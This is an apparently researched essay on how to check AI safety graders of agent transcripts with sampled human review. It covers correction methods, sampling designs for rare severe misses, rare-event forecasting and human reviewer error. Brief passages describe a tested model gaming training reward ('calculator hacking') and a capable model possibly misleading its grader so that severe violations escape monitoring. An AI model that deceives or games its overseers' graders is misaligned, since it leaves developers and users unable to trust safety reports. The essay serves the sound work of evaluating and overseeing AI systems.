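For n* = 200, N = 2,000 and R² = 0.7, the expression in brackets must equal 10. That requires (1 − π)/π to be 30, so people rate one item in 31, or 65 of the 2,000. Rating more items with the LLM would hardly reduce that number, because the minimum number of human ratings, n*(1 − R²), is 60.

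In the running example, R² is 0.61. With 100,000 graded transcripts and the best weight, 1,000 human labels give about the same precision as 2,500 labels without the grader. At ten minutes per label, avoiding the extra labels saves about 250 hours of reading. If the developer needs only the precision that 1,000 human labels would give without the grader, about 400 labels are enough with it.

Kim warns that this calculation depends on an R² estimated in an earlier pilot study, and that an overestimate leads to too few human ratings. When violations are rare, a bad overestimate is quite likely. A pilot of 200 transcripts would contain fewer than two disagreements on average. If it contained none, the estimated R² would be 1, and the formula would set the number of human ratings to zero.

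The developer can also get more from a fixed number of labels by choosing which items people label. In Kim's example, an LLM predicts human ratings well in one group of 500 items (R² = 0.8) and poorly in another group of 500 (R² = 0.3). To match 200 human ratings, the most efficient design has people rate 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second. In Kim's calculations, the savings over sampling both groups at the same rate are at most 12.9% and often much smaller.

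Sampling flags and passes separately helps somewhat more in the running example. Reading 100 flags and 900 passes instead of a random 1,000 transcripts would lower the standard error to 0.24 points.

### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can multiply the effective number of human labels by more than 1/(1 − R²). For the example grader, this limit is about 2.5, no matter how many transcripts it grades.

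They then ask how large R² can be when the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. By this they mean that the judge's agreement with people, which must be at least 50%, is no higher than the evaluated model's score. R² then cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

In a safety test, the model's score is the share of transcripts without a violation, which is 97.91% in the running example. The grader agrees with people on 99.11% of transcripts, which is higher than the model's score, so the condition is not met and the limit of two does not apply. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge that makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of the labels by at most 2/ε. Here the grader makes 890 errors and the model commits 2,090 violations, so ε is 0.43 and the limit is 4.7. The actual R²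 sets a tighter limit of 2.5.

The condition is met when the model becomes much safer. In the batch with 209 violations, the same grader would make about 49 misses and 408 false alarms, more than twice as many errors as there are violations. R² falls to 0.21, and using the grader can reduce the number of human labels needed by only about a fifth. Without the weight λ, the grader would make the estimate less precise. With 1,000 re-checks, basic prediction-powered inference would have a standard error of 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for the human labels alone.

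In experiments on general-knowledge questions and chat, Dorner and colleagues found that yes-or-no judging had a limit below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The judges date from 2024 or earlier. Better graders would not necessarily have a higher limit, because it depends on the grader's errors relative to those of the model under test, and newer models may also break fewer rules.

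This limit might not apply to a grader if judging is much easier than behaving well, which Dorner and colleagues accept can happen. Spotting that an agent deleted a project is probably easier than completing a long task without deleting anything. There is less reason to expect this advantage for subtler violations, such as deceiving a user.

### Rates, single transcripts and subgroups

The main objection to all these methods, as to sampled review in general, is that an unbiased average supports a claim about a rate but does not identify the transcripts that the grader misjudged. After 1,000 random re-checks, about 881 of the 890 wrong verdicts remain in the record. Lee and colleagues leave uncertainty about individual items to future work.

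The correction is almost no help in checking a claim that something never happened. Suppose the developer wants to say that the agent never destroyed a user's work, but the ten severe misses are all deletions. If the grader flagged no deletions and the reviewers' sample includes none of the ten, the corrected rate is 0% with a calculated standard error of zero, which makes the false claim look certain.

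A corrected total can also hide problems with the grader, since readers can't tell from 2.09% alone whether the grader made 890 errors or very few. Fiedler recommends that reports say whether a rate is raw or corrected, name the method, describe the calibration labels, and give the grader's error rates with intervals. A reader who sees a 23.4% miss rate beside the 2.09% is less likely to treat the grader's passes as proof that individual conversations were harmless.

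Rates for parts of the batch need their own human labels. Suppose 290 of the 490 misses are in the 10,000 conversations that switch language. The overall corrected rate is still unbiased, but these misses alone make the group's reported rate 2.9 points too low, and adding the average correction of 0.09 points would barely raise it. A random sample of 1,000 from the whole batch would include only about 100 of these conversations and perhaps 3 of their misses. If the developer intends to publish a separate rate for this group, reviewers should draw a larger sample from it.

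## Why rare, severe misses escape a sample

Ten of the 98,000 passes in the running example are severe misses, and any one of them would change the safety conclusion. In a random sample, those ten are no more likely to come up than any other passes. If reviewers read n passes, the chance that they draw none of the ten is very close to

(1 − n / 98,000)^10

For 300 passes, this is 97%.

| Passes re-read | Hours at ten minutes each | Chance of including at least one severe miss |
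|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 50 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 167 | 10% |
| 2,995 | 499 | 27% |
| 25,400 | 4,233 | 95% |

On average, the sample in the last row would include only two or three of the ten misses. For a 95% chance of finding all ten, reviewers would have to read all but about 500 of the passes.

A sample without a severe miss is weak evidence that the batch contains none. If reviewers read 1,000 passes and find no severe miss, the 95% upper bound is still about 290 severe misses in the batch.

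### Weighing misses by the harm they do

The false omission rate weights every miss equally, so it can rank graders in the wrong order. Suppose the developer judges a severe miss to be 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one. The example grader's 480 ordinary misses and 10 severe ones then give a loss of 480 + 10 × 1,000 = 10,480 units. The severe misses account for 95% of that loss, although they are only 2% of the misses. Another grader with 980 ordinary misses and no severe ones would have twice the false omission rate but less than a tenth of the loss.

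A random sample gives an estimate of this loss that is correct on average but almost always far too low or far too high. In a sample of 1,000 passes, each pass represents 98. About 90% of the time, the sample contains no severe miss, and the developer estimates a loss of around 480 when the true loss is 10,480. Most of the remaining samples contain exactly one severe miss, which adds 98,000 to the estimate.

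The weight of 1,000 is a judgement, and a developer who chose 100 would attribute 68% of the loss to severe misses instead of 95%. A single deletion would disprove a claim that the agent never destroyed a user's work, whatever weight the developer chose.

### Reading the riskiest passes first

The developer can find many more severe misses by concentrating review where they are likely. Suppose a program gives each pass a risk score based on features such as whether the agent ran commands that change files. The developer puts the 2,000 highest-scoring passes into a separate stratum, which contains eight of the ten severe misses. Reviewers who read the whole stratum find all eight in 333 hours. With 2,000 passes drawn at random, they would have only a 19% chance of finding at least one.

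The other two severe misses are among the remaining 96,000 passes. If reviewers read another 1,000 passes from that group at random, they have a 2% chance of finding at least one of the two. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 74,500. The eight severe misses already found are no evidence about the passes the score rated as safe, though they might reassure the developer that the score works. Even if a random sample of 1,000 from that group contained no severe misses, the group could still contain about 285.

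This remedy works only if harmful cases get high scores. Developers usually build such scores from failures they already know about, so a new type of failure could easily get a low score.

The best way to divide the reading also depends on whether the developer wants to estimate the number of severe misses or find them. *Neyman allocation* gives the most precise estimate by sampling each stratum in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. If reviewers read 1,000 passes, about 224 would come from the risky stratum and 776 from the rest, because the rest is much larger. They would find about one severe miss on average, compared with about four if all 1,000 came from the risky stratum.

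*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) draws the same distinction for tests of language models. Most work on active testing, which chooses test items unevenly, aims to estimate average performance with less testing. The paper instead directs extra runs at lightly tested prompts, to find failures that the first round missed. A developer who wants both to estimate the average and to find hidden failures needs to divide the reading between the two and keep the random part separate.

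### Sampling in proportion to possible harm

The developer can make passes more likely to be sampled the more harm a violation could do, instead of sorting them into risky and safe. Financial auditors do this with *monetary-unit sampling*, which treats every dollar in the accounts as a sampling unit. A $10,000 invoice is then 100 times as likely to be sampled as a $100 invoice, so the audit concentrates on the invoices where an error could be largest.

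The harm an agent could do might depend on its permissions. Suppose the agent was able to delete files in 5,000 of the passes, and the developer gives those a weight of 100 and the other 93,000 a weight of 1. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 843 of the 5,000 and 157 of the rest. If all ten severe misses are deletions in the 5,000, the sample has an 84% chance of including at least one, compared with 10% for a simple random sample of the same size.

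The method relies on the recorded weights. Monetary-unit sampling is poor at finding understated amounts, since an invoice recorded at a tenth of its true value is only a tenth as likely to be selected, and one missing from the books can't be selected at all. The same problem arises if an agent gains permission to delete files partway through a conversation and the log shows only the permissions it started with. That transcript gets a weight of 1 and has about a 1 in 593 chance of being selected.

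If reviewers do draw it, the developer has to count it as 593 severe misses, which would swamp the rest of the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this as "under-coverage" in *importance sampling*, where researchers sample heavily from the region where they expect failures and reweight the results. If they sample too little from another region where failures also occur, the few failures drawn from there get very large weights. The estimate can then vary wildly or collapse, even though the sample contains many failures from elsewhere.

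### Using the grader's confidence

Many graders can report how confident they are in each verdict, and reviewers could read the least confident passes. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) makes this a procedure with a statistical guarantee. A cheap judge compares two answers and keeps its verdict only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the item goes to a stronger judge, and if the strongest judge is also unsure, the system gives no verdict. The researchers set the thresholds using a small set of human labels and an exact upper bound on the disagreement rate.

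In 1,000 random trials on a set of summaries, the procedure met its target of 90% agreement with people 90.8% of the time. It gave a verdict on 55.7% of the items, and a developer could send the rest to human reviewers.

The guarantee covers average agreement, which is the wrong measure for severe misses. Even if 99% of the grader's passes were guaranteed to be correct, the remaining 1% could easily include all ten severe misses.

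Confidence scores can also be poor guides to error. When GPT-4-turbo stated its confidence as a number, only 55% of the time did it give a higher score to a verdict people agreed with than to one they rejected, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers raised this to 72% by giving the model a few labelled examples from each of several human annotators in turn and combining the results. These results come from older judges comparing pairs of answers, so current graders looking for rule violations may do better.

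Reviewing low-confidence passes works best for borderline cases, but a severe miss may not be borderline. A grader that overlooks one destructive command in a transcript of many thousands of words may pass it confidently because the rest of the transcript supports a pass. Reviewers who read only uncertain verdicts would never see that transcript.

### A second screen can share the same blind spot

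The developer could also run a different AI grader over all 98,000 passes and have people read whatever it flags. The earlier objection was to treating agreement between two unqualified tools as verification. Here the second grader only selects transcripts for people to judge, so a false alarm takes up ten minutes of a reviewer's time, while a correct flag recovers a miss.

The number of misses a second grader recovers depends on whether it fails on the same transcripts as the first. If it also misses 23.4% of violations and its errors are independent of the first grader's, it will overlook about 115 of the 490 misses. That estimate is too optimistic. When software engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program to make systems more reliable, they found that the versions failed on the same inputs more often than independent errors would predict.

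Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that experiments with program versions written by separate teams found some gain in reliability, but much less than independent failures would give. Teams make similar mistakes. Even if they didn't, their versions would still tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, that suggests the input is hard, which raises the chance that another version will fail on it too.

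Suppose 80% of violations are plain and 20% are obscure, and each grader misses 10% of the plain ones and 77% of the obscure ones. Each grader then misses 23.4% overall. But about two-thirds of the violations that the first grader missed are obscure, so the second grader will miss 54% of them. It overlooks about 265 of the 490 misses, rather than the 115 its overall miss rate would suggest, even though neither grader copied the other.

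The second screen is still worth running in this example. It recovers about 225 misses, and if its false-alarm rate matches the first grader's, reviewers spend 104 hours reading about 625 transcripts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, likewise find clear evidence that adding a different second version of a program brings some increase in reliability. But all ten severe misses could be among the obscure violations, and the second grader would then probably miss seven or eight of them too. Graders with overlapping training data could do worse.

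Misses can also cluster because of the model under test. If its developer trained it with a similar grader, the training may have favoured outputs that such graders accept, whether or not people would. A sufficiently capable model might also deliberately mislead the grader. In both cases, the grader could miss the worst violations much more often than minor ones, and tests on another model's transcripts would not reveal the difference.

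Risk scores, confidence scores and second graders are vulnerable to this if they depend on the same misleading text. The model's output cannot influence which passes the developer draws at random, so the developer should keep some random reading in every design, even though it finds few severe misses.

### Planting violations and comparing two searches

To measure how well the grader detects severe violations, a developer can add, say, 100 transcripts with known severe violations to the batch before the grader runs, then remove them before calculating the batch's rates. Suppose the grader flags 80 of them, and reviewers confirm that it also flagged 40 real severe violations. If it catches 80% of the real ones too, the batch had about 50 of them, and the grader missed about 10.

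A random sample of any practical size could not produce that estimate. The estimate depends on the planted violations being as hard to detect as the real ones. If the developer wrote obvious examples and the grader flagged 98 of the 100, the same calculation would suggest that the grader had missed fewer than one real severe violation. People can plant only the failures they can think of, and the most worrying misses may be of a type that nobody has imagined. Planting violations also measures the grader's miss rate without identifying any of the ten real misses.

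Two separate searches for real misses can provide an estimate without invented examples. Ecologists use this method, *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For severe misses, the estimate is

total = (number found by team A × number found by team B) / number found by both

Suppose two teams search all 98,000 passes with different tools and confirm each find by reading it. Team A finds five severe misses, team B finds four, and two are on both lists. The estimated total is 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. The teams have found seven between them, so about three remain.

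With such small numbers, a single case can change the estimate a lot. If the lists had one miss in common, the estimate would be 20, and with three in common it would be about 7. The teams also have to search the whole batch. If each read its own random sample of 1,000 passes, only about ten passes would be in both samples, and almost certainly none of those would be severe misses.

Capture-recapture assumes that the teams' discoveries are independent. A shared blind spot breaks that assumption and makes the estimate too low. Suppose four of the ten severe misses involve a command that neither team recognises as destructive. Team A finds four of the other six, team B finds three, and two are on both lists. The estimate is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. The teams have found five, so they would expect one more, but five remain.

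### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers are developing ways to estimate how often a language model does something too rare to show up in ordinary testing. A failure that occurs once per million queries will happen about once a day in a service that receives a million queries a day. These researchers study the tested model's behaviour rather than a grader's mistakes, but they face the same shortage of examples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

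In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in very small models with one, two or four layers. They tested methods for estimating how often a model would choose a particular token as its next output, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for most of these tokens to appear by chance. They checked the estimates against more than four billion random inputs.

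Importance sampling generally did better than fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating into its tail, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find some inputs that cause the rare output, so it fails when it can't find any. The rare output was also a single token, which is much easier to recognise than a deceptive conversation or a destroyed project.

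Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extended extrapolation to behaviours that developers worry about, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They start from the chance that a given query produces the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability, p. This can be above zero even if the model refused the first time. They convert each p into a score,

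score = −log(−log p)

and take the ten highest scores in the test set. In the tail of the distribution, these scores should rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast of the riskiest query in a much larger set.

The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For dangerous instructions, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Accuracy within a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to test further, but a safety claim usually needs a more accurate estimate.

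The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. It doesn't transfer directly to a grader's misses, because running a grader many times on one transcript shows how consistent its verdict is, and a grader with a blind spot may be wrong every time.

More recently, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, matched estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. They also showed that testing each request once can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests in one attempt each, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts each.

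An automated judge decided which of those answers were harmful, and at this scale even a very good judge can distort the result. If it mislabeled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, at random, about 63% of requests would seem to produce at least one harmful answer even if none did. Each estimate also applies only to a particular wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

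Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of less rare ones in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. If one response in ten passes a first level of severity, one in ten of those passes a second, and one in ten of those passes a third, then a response has a one in 1,000 chance of passing all three. Searching level by level takes far fewer runs than sampling until the final event occurs. They tested the method on 10 open-weight models and two frontier models, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations.

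Their experiments covered responses that were far too long or that repeated themselves, both of which software can measure on a continuous scale. Destroying a project has no obvious intermediate levels. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in actual use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate text only with the original model instead of building a separate one to sample from. They periodically shift sampling effort towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

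Which of these methods is best can depend on which errors are tolerable. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that some estimates for small models were exactly zero when the search found no examples. Their own method did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. For a developer who makes claims about severe harm, an underestimate is much worse than an overestimate, so the developer should be especially wary of an estimate of zero.

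In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested a more direct approach. They took real conversations with an earlier model, generated the next response with a new one, and used AI graders to count 20 types of misbehaviour. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses when the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live service.

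The threshold for detecting new misbehaviour was about 3 per 100,000. Ten severe misses in 100,000 transcripts would exceed it only if the graders recognised them. OpenAI used the same graders before and after release, so a violation that they consistently overlook would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would still look accurate.

### How far testing can go without other evidence

Safety engineers debated this problem before language models existed. Some aviation equipment is required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that testing alone could not support such a claim for complex software. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for some number of hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. Even a 50% chance of a billion hours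 without failure would therefore require observing a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years.

In general, after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The same reasoning gives a good approximation for passes. If reviewers read 300 and find no severe miss, the chance that the other 97,700 contain none is 300 / 98,000, or 0.3%. If they read 25,400 and find none, the chance that the rest contain none is still only 26%. A sample that size would very probably include at least one severe miss if there were ten among the passes, but it could easily include none if there were only one or two. To be 95% sure that none remain, reviewers who started with no opinion would have to read 95% of the passes.

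Evidence from other sources can reduce the number of passes reviewers need to read. Suppose the developer has good reason to be 90% sure that the batch contains no severe misses, and thinks that if there are any, there are ten. Reviewers then need to read about 7,100 passes without finding a severe miss to raise that confidence to 95%. If the developer had started at 50%, they would have needed to read about 25,000. Reading 300 would raise the confidence only from 90% to 90.3%. Nearly all of that confidence would come from the earlier evidence, so that evidence has to be sound.

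A good record is an expensive source of such evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that a development method will succeed again after n successes in n attempts, starting from no opinion:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

By this formula, the developer would need eight earlier batches without severe misses to be 90% sure that the next one has none. Reading every pass in eight batches of this size would take about 130,000 hours. The formula also assumes that the new case resembles the old ones, which Littlewood and Strigini think is often untrue of software. The same doubt would apply to a new model under test. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good record with a long test justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

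Evidence about what could have happened in each test run may greatly reduce the review time. If the agent was able to delete files in only 5,000 of the passes, and the developer can show that deletion was impossible in the other 93,000, reviewers need to read only the 5,000, which takes 833 hours. In the best case, software can compare each user's files before and after the run, and nobody has to read transcripts to look for deletions. Neither approach would work for finding cases where the agent deceived a user, because deception requires no special permission and leaves no missing files.

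In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier argument but rejected the idea that it sets a fixed numerical limit for every system. The limit depends on what evidence people can collect about a particular system and how much they already know about similar ones. They noted that faster computers had made much longer tests practical, and that the weak point was then often the *test oracle*, the means of deciding whether each result is correct. In sampled review, the oracle is the human reviewer. If reviewers overlook one severe violation in five, they would miss about two of the ten even if they read all 98,000 passes.

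## How far the human re-check can be trusted

The upper bounds calculated so far assume that reviewers make no mistakes. In practice, reviewers overlook some violations, which makes the bounds too low, and object to some acceptable transcripts, which makes them too high.

### Adjusting the bound for reviewers' mistakes

A reviewer's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of real violations that the reviewer catches. If the false omission rate is p, the chance that a randomly drawn pass is a violation and the reviewer catches it is sp. The chance that n passes all look clean is (1 − sp)^n. A clean sample of 300 limits sp to 0.99%, so the upper bound on p is 0.99% divided by s, or 1.42% for reviewers who catch 70% of violations.

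| Share of misses that reviewers catch | Upper bound after 300 clean passes | Possible misses among 98,000 passes | Clean passes needed for a 1% bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.99% | 970 | 299 |
| 90% | 1.10% | 1,080 | 332 |
| 70% | 1.42% | 1,390 | 427 |
| 50% | 1.99% | 1,950 | 598 |

Careless reviewers also make a clean sample more likely, which makes the evaluator look better to a developer who ignores reviewer sensitivity. In the running example, perfect reviewers have a 22% chance of finding no misses in 300 sampled passes, and reviewers who catch 70% of misses have a 35% chance.

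Wrongly faulting correct passes can distort the result even more than overlooking real misses, because correct passes are so common. If reviewers wrongly fault 1% of correct passes, 300 re-checks yield about three spurious misses. Counting those as real would raise the bound to 2.6% even if the sample contained no real misses. In a sample of 1,000 passes with five real misses, reviewers who make both mistakes would catch three or four of the real misses and report about ten spurious ones. The developer would then estimate about 1,320 misses in the batch instead of 490.

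The Rogan-Gladen correction works for reviewers as well as for graders, but here a small error in the assumed rate of spurious faults would change the estimate greatly. Reviewers would fault about 1.35% of passes, and the correction subtracts the 1% of passes faulted wrongly before adjusting for the reviewers' sensitivity. If the developer assumed 1.3% instead of 1%, the estimate would fall from 490 misses to about 60. Having someone recheck each apparent miss is much safer.

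Larger samples don't remove these errors. If the same reviewers re-checked a random sample of the whole batch and made the same mistakes on flags, the corrected violation rate would settle near 2.44% instead of 2.09%, however many transcripts they read.

### Why people overlook rare targets

Research on visual search gives some idea of how low reviewers' sensitivity might be. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs and found that performance became "disturbingly inaccurate" when the tool was rarely there. Later researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

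Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed an average of 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary work were found by all six.

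The radiologists also knew that the second session was an experiment. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the difference, because radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient is involved. If transcript reviewers behaved similarly, a developer who tested them on a set in which half the transcripts were violations would measure a sensitivity of 88% and report a bound of 1.13%. But their sensitivity on real passes would be 70%, so the correct bound would be 1.42%.

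One kind of target can be much rarer than targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The ten severe misses in the running example make up about 0.01% of the passes.

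Adding reviewers and taking a vote may not help, because voting improves accuracy only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

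### How much of this applies to reading transcripts

Targets are similarly rare in transcript review and mammography. About 0.5% of the passes in the running example are misses, and roughly 0.3% of ordinary screening mammograms show cancer. But reviewing a transcript is otherwise quite different from visual search. In a letter-search experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students took about three seconds to decide that the target was absent. A transcript reviewer spends ten minutes following a sequence of events, and the violation may be obvious once the reviewer reaches it.

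Extra time is not a reliable safeguard, though. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a forced delay before answering did not remove the effect. Attention may also wander during a long transcript. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes most missed rare targets to such lapses, based on a study that asked participants what they had been thinking about after one in four searches.

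The breadth of the rule probably matters too. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. When the category targets appeared less often than the specific objects, people missed 37.5% of the category targets but only 5% of the specific objects. Checking whether an agent deleted a branch is more like searching for a specific object, while checking whether it deceived the user is more like searching for a broad category.

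Deciding whether a vague remark counts as deception depends more on judgement than on search, and when deception is rare, judgement can err towards flagging too much. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts missed targets with a tendency to widen a category as clear examples of it become rare. A reviewer who has read 200 harmless transcripts might miss the next deletion, or might start to treat mild flattery as deception. I would therefore use 70% as a plausible sensitivity for planning, but not as a measurement of any particular reviewers.

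The developer can make violations less rare for reviewers, without extra review work, by mixing the sampled flags and passes in one unlabeled queue. The earlier sample of 500 flags and 1,000 passes contains 405 real violations, or 27% of the queue. Reviewers who received only the 1,000 passes would see five violations and would know that the grader had passed every transcript.

### When reviewers see the grader's verdict

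*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made errors far more common than they would be in a working system, so these figures show that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but not how often it would mislead them in practice.

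A small British study more closely resembles re-checking passes. According to Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Showing reviewers the word "pass" could similarly make them miss more errors. If they caught only 39% of wrong passes, finding none in a sample of 300 would support an upper bound no tighter than about 2.5% on the rate of wrong passes.

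The best evidence on text comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. Five workers read each excerpt from a community conversation and tagged its themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. The overlap between the tags chosen by at least three of the five and those suggested by GPT-4 was 40% when the workers had not seen the suggestions and between 81% and 87% when they had.

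Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human tags to grade the same GPT-4 model. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its tags that were right with the share of correct tags it found, was 0.47 against the independent tags and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The workers were no faster with suggestions, although they had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were.

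These results come from untrained workers on an ambiguous task, so experts applying a clear rule might be less swayed by the AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI alarms swayed inexperienced readers, while very experienced readers rated the same number of cases as unremarkable with or without the false alarms. That study had only nine readers and 20 cases. Training alone may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received erroneous AI advice still reasoned less accurately than those who did not.

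Google's *Build an expert judge* suggests saving time by having an LLM draft labels and explanations for experts to audit. This may be acceptable for improving a grader during development, but it is a poor way to estimate the grader's error rate, because reviewers who defer to the grader miss the errors the developer is trying to count.

### How often human reviewers disagree

Even careful reviewers can reach different verdicts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses and agreed on 92.57% of them, with a kappa of 0.66. But one marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that their harmful verdicts overlapped on only 93 pairs. A developer's violation count could therefore depend more on who reviewed the sample than on sampling error.

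| Study | Who judged what | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety* | Two people, 1,050 prompt-response pairs | 92.6% | 0.66 |
| *SalamahBench* (2026) | Two people per item, harmfulness of 500 items in Arabic | 94.4% | 0.82 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) | Two people per item, 90 possible rule violations | 88.9% | 0.76 |

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people agreed with the LLM judge on 86.7% of comparisons, almost as often as they agreed with each other. When the two rates are this close, the rate at which reviewers disagree with a judge can't be taken as the judge's error rate, because a second reviewer would have disagreed with the first about as often.

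Human reviewers agree less on the cases that machines get wrong. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected human labels for prompts that a strong safety classifier had misjudged, and the annotators' kappa was 0.55. They used a four-point harm scale and usually differed by only one step. The 490 transcripts that the grader missed in the running example are also machine errors, so reviewers may agree less about them than about the whole batch.

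On tasks that need clinical expertise, agreement between LLM judges and people depends heavily on the question. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three LLM judges assessed replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their average kappa with a human consensus was 0.66, but it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across individual judges and criteria. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), annotators who could not see the LLM's verdicts agreed with them on 78% to 87% of counselling examples, but the kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Both studies compare people with LLMs, so they don't show how much of the disagreement is due to LLM error.

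Some disagreement comes from faulty instructions. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of 20 years of human evaluation of computer-generated text, which found inconsistent definitions of the qualities judged and vague guidance for annotators. They conclude that agreement with people is weak evidence about a grader if nobody has shown that the human judgements are valid. The developer should therefore settle the wording of the rule, with examples of borderline cases, before anyone reads the sample.

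None of these studies asked people to judge agent transcripts many thousands of words long. Reviewers of such transcripts could disagree simply because one of them missed a command in the middle. That disagreement is easier to settle than a dispute about harm, because the reviewer who found the command can point to it.

### Choosing a review design

The cheapest design has one person judge each transcript *blind*, which means without seeing the grader's verdict. The other designs cost more or measure something different. These figures are for a sample of 300 passes at ten minutes each:

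| Design | Reading time | What it measures |
|---|---:|---|
| One reader, blind | 50 hours | How often a person and the grader disagree |
| One reader who sees the verdict | Up to 50 hours | How often a person objects to the grader's verdict |
| Two blind readers, with a third person settling disputes | 100 hours, plus the disputes | Disagreement between people, and errors confirmed by a third person |
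| Planting 50 known violations among the passes | 8 hours extra, plus preparation | The reviewers' sensitivity to violations of the planted kinds |
| Same person judges 10% again, blind | 5 hours extra | How stable that person's judgement is |

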